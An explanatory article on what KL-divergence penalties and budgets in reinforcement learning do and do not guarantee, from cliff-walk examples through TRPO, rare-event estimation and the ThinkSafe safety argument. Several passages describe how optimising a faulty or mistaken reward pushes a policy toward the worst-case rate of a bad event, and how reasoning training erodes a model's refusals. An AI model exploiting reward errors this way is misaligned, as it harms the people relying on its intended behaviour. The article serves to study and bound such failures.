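# KL-divergence objectives in reinforcement learning: what they do and do not guarantee

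## Policies, trajectories and the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may include behaviour the designers did not intend. A common precaution is to start from an agent whose behaviour people already know and add a term to the training objective that depends on how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. Most methods measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 as a measure of how well one can use data to distinguish two probability distributions.

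A small KL divergence between a new agent and a safe old one does not always mean that the new agent behaves almost like the old one and is therefore safe too. That depends on which two distributions the designer compares, in which direction, and how she uses the result.

### An agent on a cliff path

An agent walks three steps along a path at the top of a cliff. At each moment it is in one of two *states*, standing or fallen. A state is a description of the situation complete enough to determine the odds of what comes next. Before each step, a standing agent chooses between two *actions*, stepping on the inner side of the path or on the rim. The inner side always holds, but the rim crumbles one time in five and the agent falls. A fallen agent stays fallen for the rest of the episode and has no more choices to make. The chance of crumbling is one of the environment's *transition probabilities*,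 which give the chance of each next state after each state and action.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The known agent's policy is the *reference policy*, the fixed policy from which the designer measures divergence. Suppose the known agent steps on the rim with probability 0.1. After some training, an agent following the new policy steps on the rim with probability 0.3.

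A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions, which here is one complete walk. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each trajectory, and these probabilities make up the *trajectory distribution*. Three inner steps in a row have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the reference policy and 0.7³ = 0.343 under the new one. A walk that takes the rim, which holds, then the inner side, then the rim again, which crumbles, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.0014, under the reference policy and seven times that under the new one.

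A *bad event* is a set of trajectories that the designer wants to be rare, here those that include a fall. The reference agent survives each step with probability 0.98 and so falls in 5.9% of walks. The new agent survives each step with probability 0.94 and falls in 16.9%.

A coarser description of behaviour is the *occupancy measure*, which gives the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. For episodes of fixed length, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) averages the probability of being in a state over all the moments of the episode. The cliff walk has four moments, the start of the walk and the end of each of its three steps. Averaged over these, the new agent spends 8.6% of its time fallen, against 3.0% for the reference agent. That 8.6% is only about half the new agent's 16.9% chance of ever falling, because a fall on the last step counts for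 only one of the four moments. The occupancy of a bad state can therefore be much lower than the chance of ever reaching it.

For long or endless tasks researchers use a discounted version. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, write it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, gives later steps less weight. The version over state-action pairs keeps the whole policy wherever the agent actually goes: as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, dividing the share of a pair by the share of its state gives back the probability of the action. The version over states alone loses that information.

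### Total variation and KL

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For whole walks on the cliff, TV is 0.386, because the event "at least one step on the rim" has probability 0.657 under the new policy and 0.271 under the reference. No other event gives a larger difference, since every walk that touches the rim is more likely under the new policy and the single walk that never does is less likely.

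TV is easy to interpret. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1, and a TV of 0.386 means that the probability of any event, such as a fall, differs by at most 38.6 percentage points between the two distributions. TV also limits differences in reward. If every reward lies between 0 and R, the expected discounted rewards of two policies differ by at most R/(1 − γ) times the TV between their occupancy measures, according to the bound that Rafailov and colleagues use.

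*KL divergence* is less direct. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For a single choice of action on the cliff, KL(new‖reference) is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or 0.154 nats. For the whole walk, it is 0.434 nats.

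KL is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance. It is asymmetric, so swapping the policies changes the same two figures to 0.116 and 0.342. It also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a small KL from A to B and from B to C puts no general limit on the KL from A to C. Finally, KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives any probability, however small, to an outcome outside the *support* of Q, which is the set of outcomes to which Q gives a probability above zero.

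The KL divergence is used despite its awkwardness partly because it limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance (TV) is at most the square root of half the KL. It is also used partly because it splits into a sum over time steps, which TV does not.

### The direction matters

KL(new‖reference) averages over what the new policy does, so it is large when the new policy does things that the reference almost never does. KL(reference‖new) averages over what the reference does, so it is large when the new policy no longer does something that the reference does regularly.

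The two directions of the KL divergence have similar values in the cliff example above, but they can differ widely. If the reference agent steps on the rim only once in a million choices and the new agent's probability stays at 0.3, KL(new‖reference) is 3.53 nats per choice and KL(reference‖new) is only 0.36. If instead the reference agent uses the rim 30% of the time and the new agent uses it once in a million choices, the two values are swapped.

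Machine-learning papers usually call KL(new‖reference) the "reverse" KL and KL(reference‖new) the "forward" KL. Under the reverse KL, a policy that collapses to a single mode, meaning a cluster of likely outcomes, still incurs a penalty, though it can be small. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning diffusion models, slightly overstates this when it says that a policy "can collapse to a single mode without penalty". An outcome the new policy drops contributes exactly zero to the sum, but its probability must go to other outcomes, which then contribute more. If an agent keeps only a set of outcomes to which the reference gave probability m, and preserves their relative odds, the KL is ln(1/m) nats. For m = 0.7, that is the 0.36 nats just computed.

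The reverse direction, KL(new‖base), seems right for safety, since the usual worry is that training will introduce new behavior. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) measured this in a simulation. The base policy was a bell curve, and the new policy was the same curve with 5% of its probability moved to a new mode six standard deviations away. This change added about 0.70 nats to KL(new‖base) and about 0.05 to KL(base‖new). As the new mode moved further away, the first figure grew with the square of the distance, while the second stayed the same.

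In the same simulation, when the main curve also drifted harmlessly by two standard deviations, KL(new‖base) was 2.00 nats without the new and possibly dangerous habit and 2.62 nats with it. From the total alone, it would be hard to tell whether 2.62 nats came entirely from harmless drift or partly from the new habit.

The safety argument also doesn't settle which direction trains better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on only one small language model and one kind of task, mathematical reasoning. It found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than the task needed.

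The infinity also matters in practice. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied reference policies fitted to demonstrations, with a predicted action and a variance around it. The experimenters fixed the predicted actions at a quality that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varied only the variance. As the variance shrank towards zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell. An overconfident reference policy puts a near-infinite penalty on nearly every alternative action, whether that action is dangerous or merely different.

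### The chain rule

We could compute the 0.434 nats for the whole walk by listing every trajectory, but there is a shorter way, which most methods that use KL rely on.

The probability of a trajectory is a product, which *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes out as

π(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the last factor is the environment's transition probability. Write the same product for the reference policy π₀ and divide. The starting state and the transition probabilities are identical in both products, so they cancel, and what remains is the product of the ratios π(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ). The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Averaging the sum over trajectories of the new policy gives the chain rule in the form that Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in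 *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove as a lemma:

KL(trajectories of π ‖ trajectories of π₀) = E_π [ Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ) ]

The trajectory KL is the expected sum of the per-step action KLs. On the cliff, the new agent is still standing at its first, second and third choices with probabilities 1, 0.94 and 0.8836, so it makes 2.82 choices on average. Each choice contributes 0.1537 nats, so the trajectory KL is 0.434 nats. If the designer knows both policies, she can compute the divergence along any walk she observes the new agent take, without knowing how often the rim crumbles.

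This is convenient for language models. Lang and colleagues point out that one can treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The trajectory KL of an answer is then a sum over its tokens, and the training software already has each token's probability under both policies.

The trajectory KL depends on length. A per-step KL of 0.154 nats adds up to a modest total over three steps, but to 154 nats over a thousand. The expectation is also over states that the new policy visits, so even large differences between the two policies don't affect the trajectory KL if they occur only in states the new policy never reaches.

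More seriously, the cancellation requires the same environment on both sides. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) derives the KL between two decision processes with different transition probabilities, and the ratio of those probabilities remains in the sum alongside the ratio of the policies. Suppose the reference agent set its good record last summer, when the rim crumbled one time in fifty, and the rim crumbles more often this year. The per-step action KLs still compare the two policies correctly, but their sum is no longer the divergence between this year's walks and last year's. Even an agent with an exact copy of the old policy, and so an action KL of zero, would fall more often than the reference agent did.

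Discounting causes a smaller mismatch. The objective in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the KL at step t by γᵗ, so the quantity it penalises is smaller than the KL of the full trajectory. It equals what the trajectory KL would be if the episode ended with probability 1 − γ after every step. A limit on the discounted sum therefore does little to constrain what happens late in a long episode.

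### What a summary can lose

Designers usually care about only some features of a trajectory, such as where the agent ended up or whether it fell. For any such summary, the KL divergence between its distributions under two policies is at most the KL divergence between the policies' trajectory distributions, by the *data-processing inequality*.

The proof is the chain rule again, as *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays it out. Let X be the summary and Z everything else about the trajectory. Then

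KL(X and Z together) = KL(X) + average KL(Z given X)

and since the last term cannot be negative, KL(X) cannot exceed the left-hand side. The last term is also the exact size of the loss. On the cliff, the KL for the plain fact of whether the agent fell is 0.075 nats out of 0.434. The remaining 0.358 nats come from differences between walks with the same outcome, chiefly how often a surviving agent had tried its luck on the rim.

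| Object of comparison | TV | KL(new‖reference) | KL(reference‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice of action | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Whole trajectory | 0.386 | 0.434 | 0.342 |
| Whether the agent fell | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Share of time standing or fallen | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.027 |

This inequality is what makes a KL term relevant to safety. Whether a bad event happened is a two-valued summary of the trajectory, so a cap on the trajectory KL also caps the KL between the two policies' probabilities of that event. This holds for any such event, including one nobody thought of beforehand.

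*Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) proves a similar bound for occupancy measures: the KL between two policies' discounted state-action occupancies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average action KL over the states that the first policy visits. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100. The bound follows from the process that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. Its last state and action follow the occupancy measure exactly, and they are part of the trajectory, so the KL between occupancies is at most the KL between trajectories.

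The converse does not hold, since two policies can differ and still visit the same states. If the rim never crumbled, both agents would stand on the path for the whole walk, and the KL between their states would be zero however differently they chose their steps. A lemma in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the general result that all policies have the same state occupancy when actions have no influence on the next state.

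### Penalty, budget, or something to maximise

A designer can put a KL term to three uses, and they come with quite different guarantees.

A *KL penalty* subtracts β times the KL from the reward, and training maximises the difference. β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL. It does not alone determine how far the policy will move, because that also depends on how much reward is available. A single choice on the cliff shows this, with the original reference probability of 0.1 for the rim, β = 1 and the risk of falling ignored. If the rim carries a bonus of 1.35, the best policy under the penalty steps there with probability 0.3. If the bonus is 5, that probability rises to 0.94, and the KL is 1.96 nats.

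A *KL budget* caps the KL at a set number of nats. With a budget of 0.154 nats for the same choice, the probability of a rim step rises to 0.3 and no further, whether the bonus is 5 or 5,000. For any one fixed reward, a suitable β would give the same result. But that β depends on the reward, and a designer who fears that the reward contains mistakes does not know how large the mistaken bonuses are. A guarantee that holds for every possible reward therefore requires the budget, and requires that training stay within it.

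The third use trains a policy to maximise its KL divergence from an *unsafe* reference policy. By the data-processing inequality, an upper bound on the trajectory KL also bounds the KL of every summary of the trajectory, but a large trajectory KL does not imply a large KL for any particular summary. Two agents might lead with opposite feet on every step of a path and still fall off the cliff equally often.

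Seven cases cover the main ways in which researchers have used these ideas, or run into their limits:

1. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and constrained policy optimisation limit the KL of each single update, measured from the policy just before it.
2. Developers who fine-tune a language model on a learned reward subtract a KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point.
3. The same penalty faces a harder test when the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough.
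4. Sometimes the reference policy is itself a learned imitation of trusted behaviour, and its probabilities are least reliable in situations the demonstrations never covered.
5. A designer can penalise changes in the actions an agent takes or changes in the states it visits, and a small change in one may be a large change in the other.
6. Stricter methods cap the ratio between the new and the reference probability of every outcome, or keep the agent within the support of a safe policy.
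7. The last method trains an agent to maximise its KL divergence from an adversary whose policy is deliberately unsafe.

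## From a KL bound to the probability of a bad event

Suppose a designer has kept a new policy within a KL budget and wants to know how likely a disaster now is. Let q be the reference policy's probability of the bad event, p the new policy's, and D the trajectory KL, KL(new‖reference). By the data-processing inequality, the KL for the event alone is at most D:

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

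The left side is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, with probabilities p and q of a bad event. The designer knows D, may know q, and has to solve for p. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove in *Fano's inequality for random variables* that the inequality also holds for any score between 0 and 1, with the two expected scores in place of p and q, so the same bounds apply when harm varies in degree.

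### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known way to solve for p is Pinsker's inequality, which gives a rough answer with a short proof. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, presents a version that starts from the two coins. Take p larger than q, the case that matters for safety. Hold the first coin at p and let the second coin's probability x slide from p down to q. The divergence starts at zero, and differentiating it with respect to x shows how much it gains on the way:

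p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = ∫ (p − x) / (x(1 − x)) dx, for x from q to p

The product x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, its value at x = 1/2. Putting 1/4 in its place can only make the integral smaller, and the integral of 4(p − x) from q to p is 2(p − q)². So 2(p − q)² is at most D, which means

p ≤ q + √(D/2)

This argument works for every event, including the one whose probability differs most between the two policies. That difference is the total variation distance, so TV ≤ √(D/2), which is how textbooks usually state the inequality.

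For the walk along the cliff, q is 5.9% and D is 0.434 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the new agent's chance of falling is at most 52%. The true chance is 16.9%. Because TV is symmetric, the inequality also holds with the KL in the other direction, which is 0.342 nats and lowers the upper bound to 47%.

The constant in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. Canonne compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one and finds that the ratio of KL to TV² tends to 2 as the bias shrinks. But both probabilities in this example are close to one half, and a designer hopes that disasters are much rarer than that.

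### Divergences above two nats

Once D reaches 2 nats, √(D/2) is at least 1 and Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber found an inequality in the 1970s that doesn't break down in this way:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), and so p ≤ q + √(1 − e^(−D))

The proof takes the larger and the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) for each outcome x. The larger values add up to 1 + TV and the smaller ones to 1 − TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))², which is at least e^(−D) by Jensen's inequality.

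At D = 2, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits TV to 0.93, and at D = 10 to 0.99998. Canonne shows that it is never weaker than Pinsker's inequality by more than a factor of √2, and the gap approaches that factor only when D is small. Statisticians use it to prove how many samples a test needs, because those proofs depend on two distributions remaining even slightly confusable. It is much less useful for safety. If q is one in a million and D is 10, it guarantees only that the agent will avoid the disaster with a probability of at least about twenty in a million.

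Canonne also cites a sharper inequality by Igor Vajda, though he finds it cumbersome. It wouldn't help much here, because all of these inequalities bound TV. They have to hold for common and rare events alike, so they don't use the fact that q is small.

### The exact limit for a rare event

Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events mainly because its proof replaces x(1 − x) with 1/4. When x is one in a million, x(1 − x) is about 250,000 times smaller than 1/4.

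A gentler replacement does better. Between q and p, the product x(1 − x) is at most p, so the integral is at least (p − q)²/(2p). Solving for p gives

p ≤ q + √(2qD) + 2D

For small q, the limit now grows in proportion to D rather than to its square root. With q = one in a million and D = 0.01, the limit is 2.0%, compared with 7.1% from Pinsker's inequality. Such refinements are standard for small probabilities, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses one to show how loose Pinsker's inequality is in that range.

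The designer can also skip the relaxations and find the largest p that satisfies the two-coin inequality. It has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the search interval. As the textbook notes, the result is always at least as tight as any of the relaxations.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive a simple form that is good enough for mental arithmetic. The terms p · ln p and (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) together are never below −ln 2. The term −(1 − p) · ln(1 − q) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is p · ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ D, or

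p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

For an event that the reference policy produces once in a million episodes, the limits on p are as follows.

| Trajectory KL (nats) | Exact limit | Simple form | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 19.5% | no limit | 93.0% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.2% | no limit | 99.7% |
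| 10 | 76.3% | 77.4% | no limit | 99.998% |
| 13.8 | 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The exact limit is far tighter than the Pinsker limit, but even at D = 0.01, which sounds like a very strict budget, it allows the event to become nearly 1,600 times more likely. To guarantee at most a tenfold increase, the designer would need a budget of 0.000014 nats for the whole trajectory. For a rare event, D should be considered small only if it is small compared with q.

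A policy can produce the bad event every time at a KL of ln(1/q), which gives the 13.8 nats in the last row. Because of the logarithm, making the event much rarer under the reference policy adds little protection. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes 20.7 nats, only 6.9 more. Removing a one-in-a-million event takes −ln(1 − q), or about one millionth of a nat, so you can hardly tell from the total KL whether training has made the agent safer in this respect.

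Language models reach such totals easily. An average of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. A divergence of 10 nats allows a failure that used to occur once in a million answers to occur in up to 76% of them.

To reach the exact limit, a policy must raise the total probability of the bad event to p while preserving the relative odds of all outcomes inside the event and of all outcomes outside it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of a completion as a product of next-token probabilities, and any distribution over texts can be factored this way. Some next-token policy therefore always reaches the limit, although a particular neural network may be unable to represent it. In the cliff example, the agent controls where it steps but not whether the rim crumbles, so no policy with a KL of 0.434 nats comes close to the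 exact limit of 37%.

These are worst cases, and most policies 10 nats from the reference policy differ from it mostly in ways unrelated to the bad event. Still, optimisation can find the worst case. If a faulty reward gives a fixed bonus for the bad event and is otherwise constant, the best policy under a KL penalty is exactly the worst-case policy, which raises the event's probability without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes within the event or outside it.

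### A large KL can come from a small change

Pinsker's inequality has no general converse, because two policies can have a large KL and still behave almost identically.

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers exactly like its reference, except that in 1% of cases it produces one particular text of 1,000 tokens, to which the reference gave an average log-probability of −1 nat per token, or a total probability of e^(−1000). The total variation distance between the two models is 0.01, but the KL is 9.9 nats, because that text contributes 0.01 times a log-ratio of 995. The KL would be the same whether the text was a harmless poem or a recipe for poison. A KL of about 10 nats is therefore compatible with both a model that behaves as before 99% of the time and one that fails catastrophically in three answers out of four.

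*Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while their KL is arbitrarily high. An upper bound on KL in terms of TV, called a *reverse Pinsker inequality*, therefore needs an extra assumption. In *f-Divergence Inequalities*, Sason and Verdú (2015) develop several such bounds by also using information about the *probability ratio*, the new policy's probability of an outcome divided by the reference policy's. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) states a typical set of assumptions: the new distribution stays within the support of the reference distribution, and the ratio has a known minimum m and maximum M.

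*A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) finds the best possible bounds of this type. For KL the bound is

KL ≤ TV · ( M · ln M / (M − 1) − m · ln(1/m) / (1 − m) )

The bound follows from the shape of the function r · ln r, whose average over the reference distribution is the KL when r is the probability ratio. The function is convex, so its curve lies on or below the straight lines joining its points at r = m, r = 1 and r = M. For one choice of step on the cliff, the ratios are 3 and 7/9 and TV is 0.2, and the bound equals the KL, 0.154 nats. The bound is also exact for the inserted text, where M is e^1000/100. Since ln M is about 995, the bound is 9.9 nats even though TV is only 0.01.

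When the set of outcomes is finite and the reference gives each a nonzero probability, the ratio has a maximum. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (Sason, 2015) tightens an earlier bound for this case. But bounds of this kind depend on the smallest probability in the reference distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most e^(−10,820). A reverse Pinsker inequality that grows with the logarithm of the inverse of this probability would allow a KL divergence of more than 10,000 nats even at a TV of 0.01.

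A known maximum ratio M would also directly limit the probability of the bad event, p, to at most M times q, and some methods cap the ratio for this reason. The lack of a converse matters most for methods that push an agent away from an unsafe policy.

### What the designer must know

The exact limit is a theorem, but to use it the designer must know that three conditions hold.

She must know that q is small, because a policy that stays close to the reference policy keeps its bad behavior as well as its good. If the reference model already gives dangerous advice in 5% of answers, a policy with D = 0 does too. But she does not need to know q precisely. At D = 1, the limit on p is 9.5% if q is one in a million, 11.8% if q is one in a hundred thousand, and still only 22% if q is one in a thousand.

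The guarantee holds only if both policies face the same environment, which for a language model includes the prompts. If the developer measured q on ordinary questions and the public then sends deliberate attacks, the old q no longer applies, even if nobody has retrained the model. The developer can restore the guarantee by measuring q again under the new conditions.

D must also cover the whole trajectory. A KL per token, a discounted sum, or the KL of the latest update can each be far smaller than the quantity in the theorem. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-coin inequality still holds after averaging, so an average KL over prompts limits the average rate of bad answers over the same prompts, but not the rate on any one prompt. An average of 0.01 nats could come from one prompt with a KL of 10 nats and 999 with a KL of zero.

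### Estimating a probability too small to observe

The obvious way to estimate q is to run the reference policy many times and count the failures, but this takes many runs when q is small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event of probability μ occurs about once in every 1/μ ordinary roll-outs (complete runs). A developer who runs the reference 10,000 times and sees no failure can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3 in 10,000.

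Knowing that q is tiny improves the guarantee by less than one might expect. At D = 0.01, the exact limit on p is 0.52% with the ceiling on q from the clean test of 10,000 runs, compared with 0.16% if the developer knew that q was one in a million. At D = 10, the test places no limit on p, while the smaller q still limits it to 76%.

The developer could also test the new policy itself. After about 1,900 roll-outs without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that p is below 0.16%, which is as good as the KL guarantee at D = 0.01 with q = one in a million. For a failure that testers can recognise and safely provoke, ordinary testing may be less work than enforcing such a tight KL budget. But the KL guarantee covers every policy within the budget, including ones that training has yet to produce. It also lets the developer do the dangerous testing once, on the reference policy, instead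 of repeating it on each new version.

The rates that matter for a widely used model may be much lower than either test can detect. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate by naive sampling, and points out that such events will eventually happen when a model is used at large scale. It adopts a set-up that Wu and Hilton introduced in 2025 and splits the rare event into stages. A program scores how close each sample is to the failure, raises the required score step by step, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of getting from one level to the next. For example, if there are six levels and one in ten of the samples that reach each level pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each of the six probabilities is easy to estimate.

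Squared error is a poor way to evaluate such estimators. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹². *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore introduces a family of *proper scoring rules*, error measures that reward honest probability estimates, designed for very small probabilities. It also discusses estimates based on a model's internal activations. Some of these use *whitening*, which removes correlations between activations but does not make them independent. The resulting distortion mostly makes estimates of rare-event probabilities too high. For a safety guarantee, overestimates are better than underestimates, because an estimate of q that is too low makes the limit on p too low as well.

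Another approach samples from a *proposal*, a model altered to fail more often. To correct for the alteration, it weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Learning where the failures are is hard because ordinary roll-outs contain almost none. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes this easier by separating the definition of failure from the signal used to find failures. The developer first fixes the definition of the failure whose probability she wants. A surrogate signal that is easier to compute then only has to indicate which direction to move the proposal, so it need not rank every trajectory correctly.

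*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses generation at intervals and shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure, based on the model's internal representations. In experiments on safety-related tasks with small and large models, it estimated rare-event probabilities more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

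All of these methods estimate q, but the guarantee needs an upper bound on it. If an estimator misses an unusual route to the failure, its estimate can be stable and still much too low. The figures above show that a tenfold error is tolerable at D = 1, but a missed route can cause an error of any size. The methods also need someone to specify the failure in advance. The KL bound applies to unforeseen events too, but nobody has a value of q for those.

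### ThinkSafe: a safety argument with two bounds

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses these inequalities in its argument for a method of repairing the safety training of language models. Training a model to reason about mathematics or code can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The method restores this tendency by fine-tuning the model on its own answers. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, then discards every answer that a classifier, Llama-Guard-3, marks as unsafe. For harmless prompts, it uses the model's ordinary answers, filtered in the same way.

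The filtered answers follow a target distribution in which unsafe answers have a probability of exactly zero. Let δ be KL(target‖new), the divergence from this target to the fine-tuned model. Lee and colleagues prove that the new model's probability of an unsafe answer is at most

1 − e^(−δ)

This is the exact two-coin bound with the target's coin, which never lands on "bad", as the first argument of the KL. With δ = 0.01, it limits the probability of an unsafe answer to 1.0%, while Pinsker's inequality would give 7.1%. The direction matters because KL(new‖target) would be infinite if the new model gave any unsafe answer nonzero probability, as language models generally do.

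Lee and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in a model's usefulness. They prove that, on harmless prompts, the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, changes by at most the share of answers the filter rejects plus √(δ/2). For the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the filter rejected 0.74% of the answers to harmless prompts. If δ were 0.01, the average score could change by up to 7.8 percentage points. Pinsker's inequality is a reasonable choice here because correct answers are common and a designer can tolerate a change of a few points.

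Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish that fine-tuning on finite data makes δ small, so the real evidence that the method works is their benchmark results. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 35.05% to 9.14%, while the model's average score on reasoning tests rose slightly, from 76.08% to 78.42%. The HarmBench result also implies a lower bound on δ. Solving 9.14% = 1 − e^(−δ) gives 0.096 nats, so on those prompts the fine-tuned model is on average at least that far from any distribution of wholly safe answers.

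δ is again a total over the whole answer, and reasoning models write long answers. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens. With δ = 2, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe answer is 86%, and Pinsker's inequality places no limit on the loss of usefulness.

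## Limiting each policy update: TRPO and constrained policy optimisation

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the one just before it, so the reference policy changes with every update instead of staying fixed as in the objectives discussed so far. The original purpose was reliable learning rather than safety. The agent collects its data under the old policy, and those data become less informative about the new policy the further it moves from the old one. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) later used the same mathematics to keep a cost below a limit.

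### The surrogate objective

The *return* J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, minus the expected return from following the old policy from the start. An exact identity connects the two policies:

J(new) = J(old) + E_new [ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The average is over states the new policy visits, but the new policy has not been run yet. TRPO therefore maximises a *surrogate objective* L(new), which uses the new policy's action probabilities but the old policy's states.

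The cliff walk shows how accurate this approximation is. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and training raises the probability of a rim step from 0.1 to 0.3. The surrogate estimate of the new agent's chance of falling is then 17.4%, and the true figure is 16.9%. The estimate is slightly too high because it assumes that the new agent reaches its later choices as often as the old agent did. For an agent that always takes the rim, the estimate is 57.7% and the true figure is 48.8%. This policy change is 4.5 times as large as the first, but the error is 19 times as large. On a path of 100 steps, even the change from 0.1 to 0.3 gives an estimate of 141%, which is impossible for a probability.

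At the old policy, L and J have the same value and gradient. A small enough step that improves L therefore also improves J, but we can't tell from this alone how small the step must be.

### The improvement bound

Schulman and colleagues bound the error. Let α be the largest TV distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The proof compares, step by step, an agent following the old policy with one following the new policy.

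1. TV is the smallest possible chance that two random choices differ, if we may correlate them as we like. We can therefore arrange the two walks so that, in any state they share, the agents choose different actions with probability at most α.
2. The old policy's average advantage in each state is zero. The new policy's average can differ from zero only when the agents disagree, so it is at most 2αε in size.
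3. By step t, the agents have disagreed at least once with probability at most αt. Only then can they be in different states, and the new policy's average advantage in two states differs by at most 4αε. The error at step t is therefore at most 4α²εt.
4. Weighting step t by γᵗ and adding up all the steps turns t into γ/(1 − γ)².

The result is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² · α²

The error grows with α² because the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement between the agents and becomes inaccurate only from the second onwards. In the last step, Schulman and colleagues replace α² with the largest KL in any state, using TV² ≤ KL, which is looser than Pinsker's inequality by a factor of two. Work on language models, such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still starts from this bound.

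Suppose each update maximises L(new) minus this penalty. The old policy scores J(old), so the maximum is at least J(old), and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that maximum. The return therefore never falls from one update to the next, provided that the advantages are exact and each update finds the maximum.

The penalty constant, 4εγ/(1 − γ)², is large. At γ = 0.99 it is 39,600ε, so a KL of 0.01 nats gives a penalty of 396ε. The surrogate can rise by at most 2αε/(1 − γ), which is 14ε at that KL, so the bound cannot guarantee that such an update improves the policy. The possible gain exceeds the penalty only if the largest KL in any state is below about 0.000013 nats. Using Pinsker's inequality at full strength would halve the constant, which would make little difference.

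### Average KL instead of maximum KL

Schulman and colleagues say that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. They also found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that works reliably, so TRPO instead limits the KL divergence of each update to at most δ. They set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments, nearly 800 times the figure just computed.

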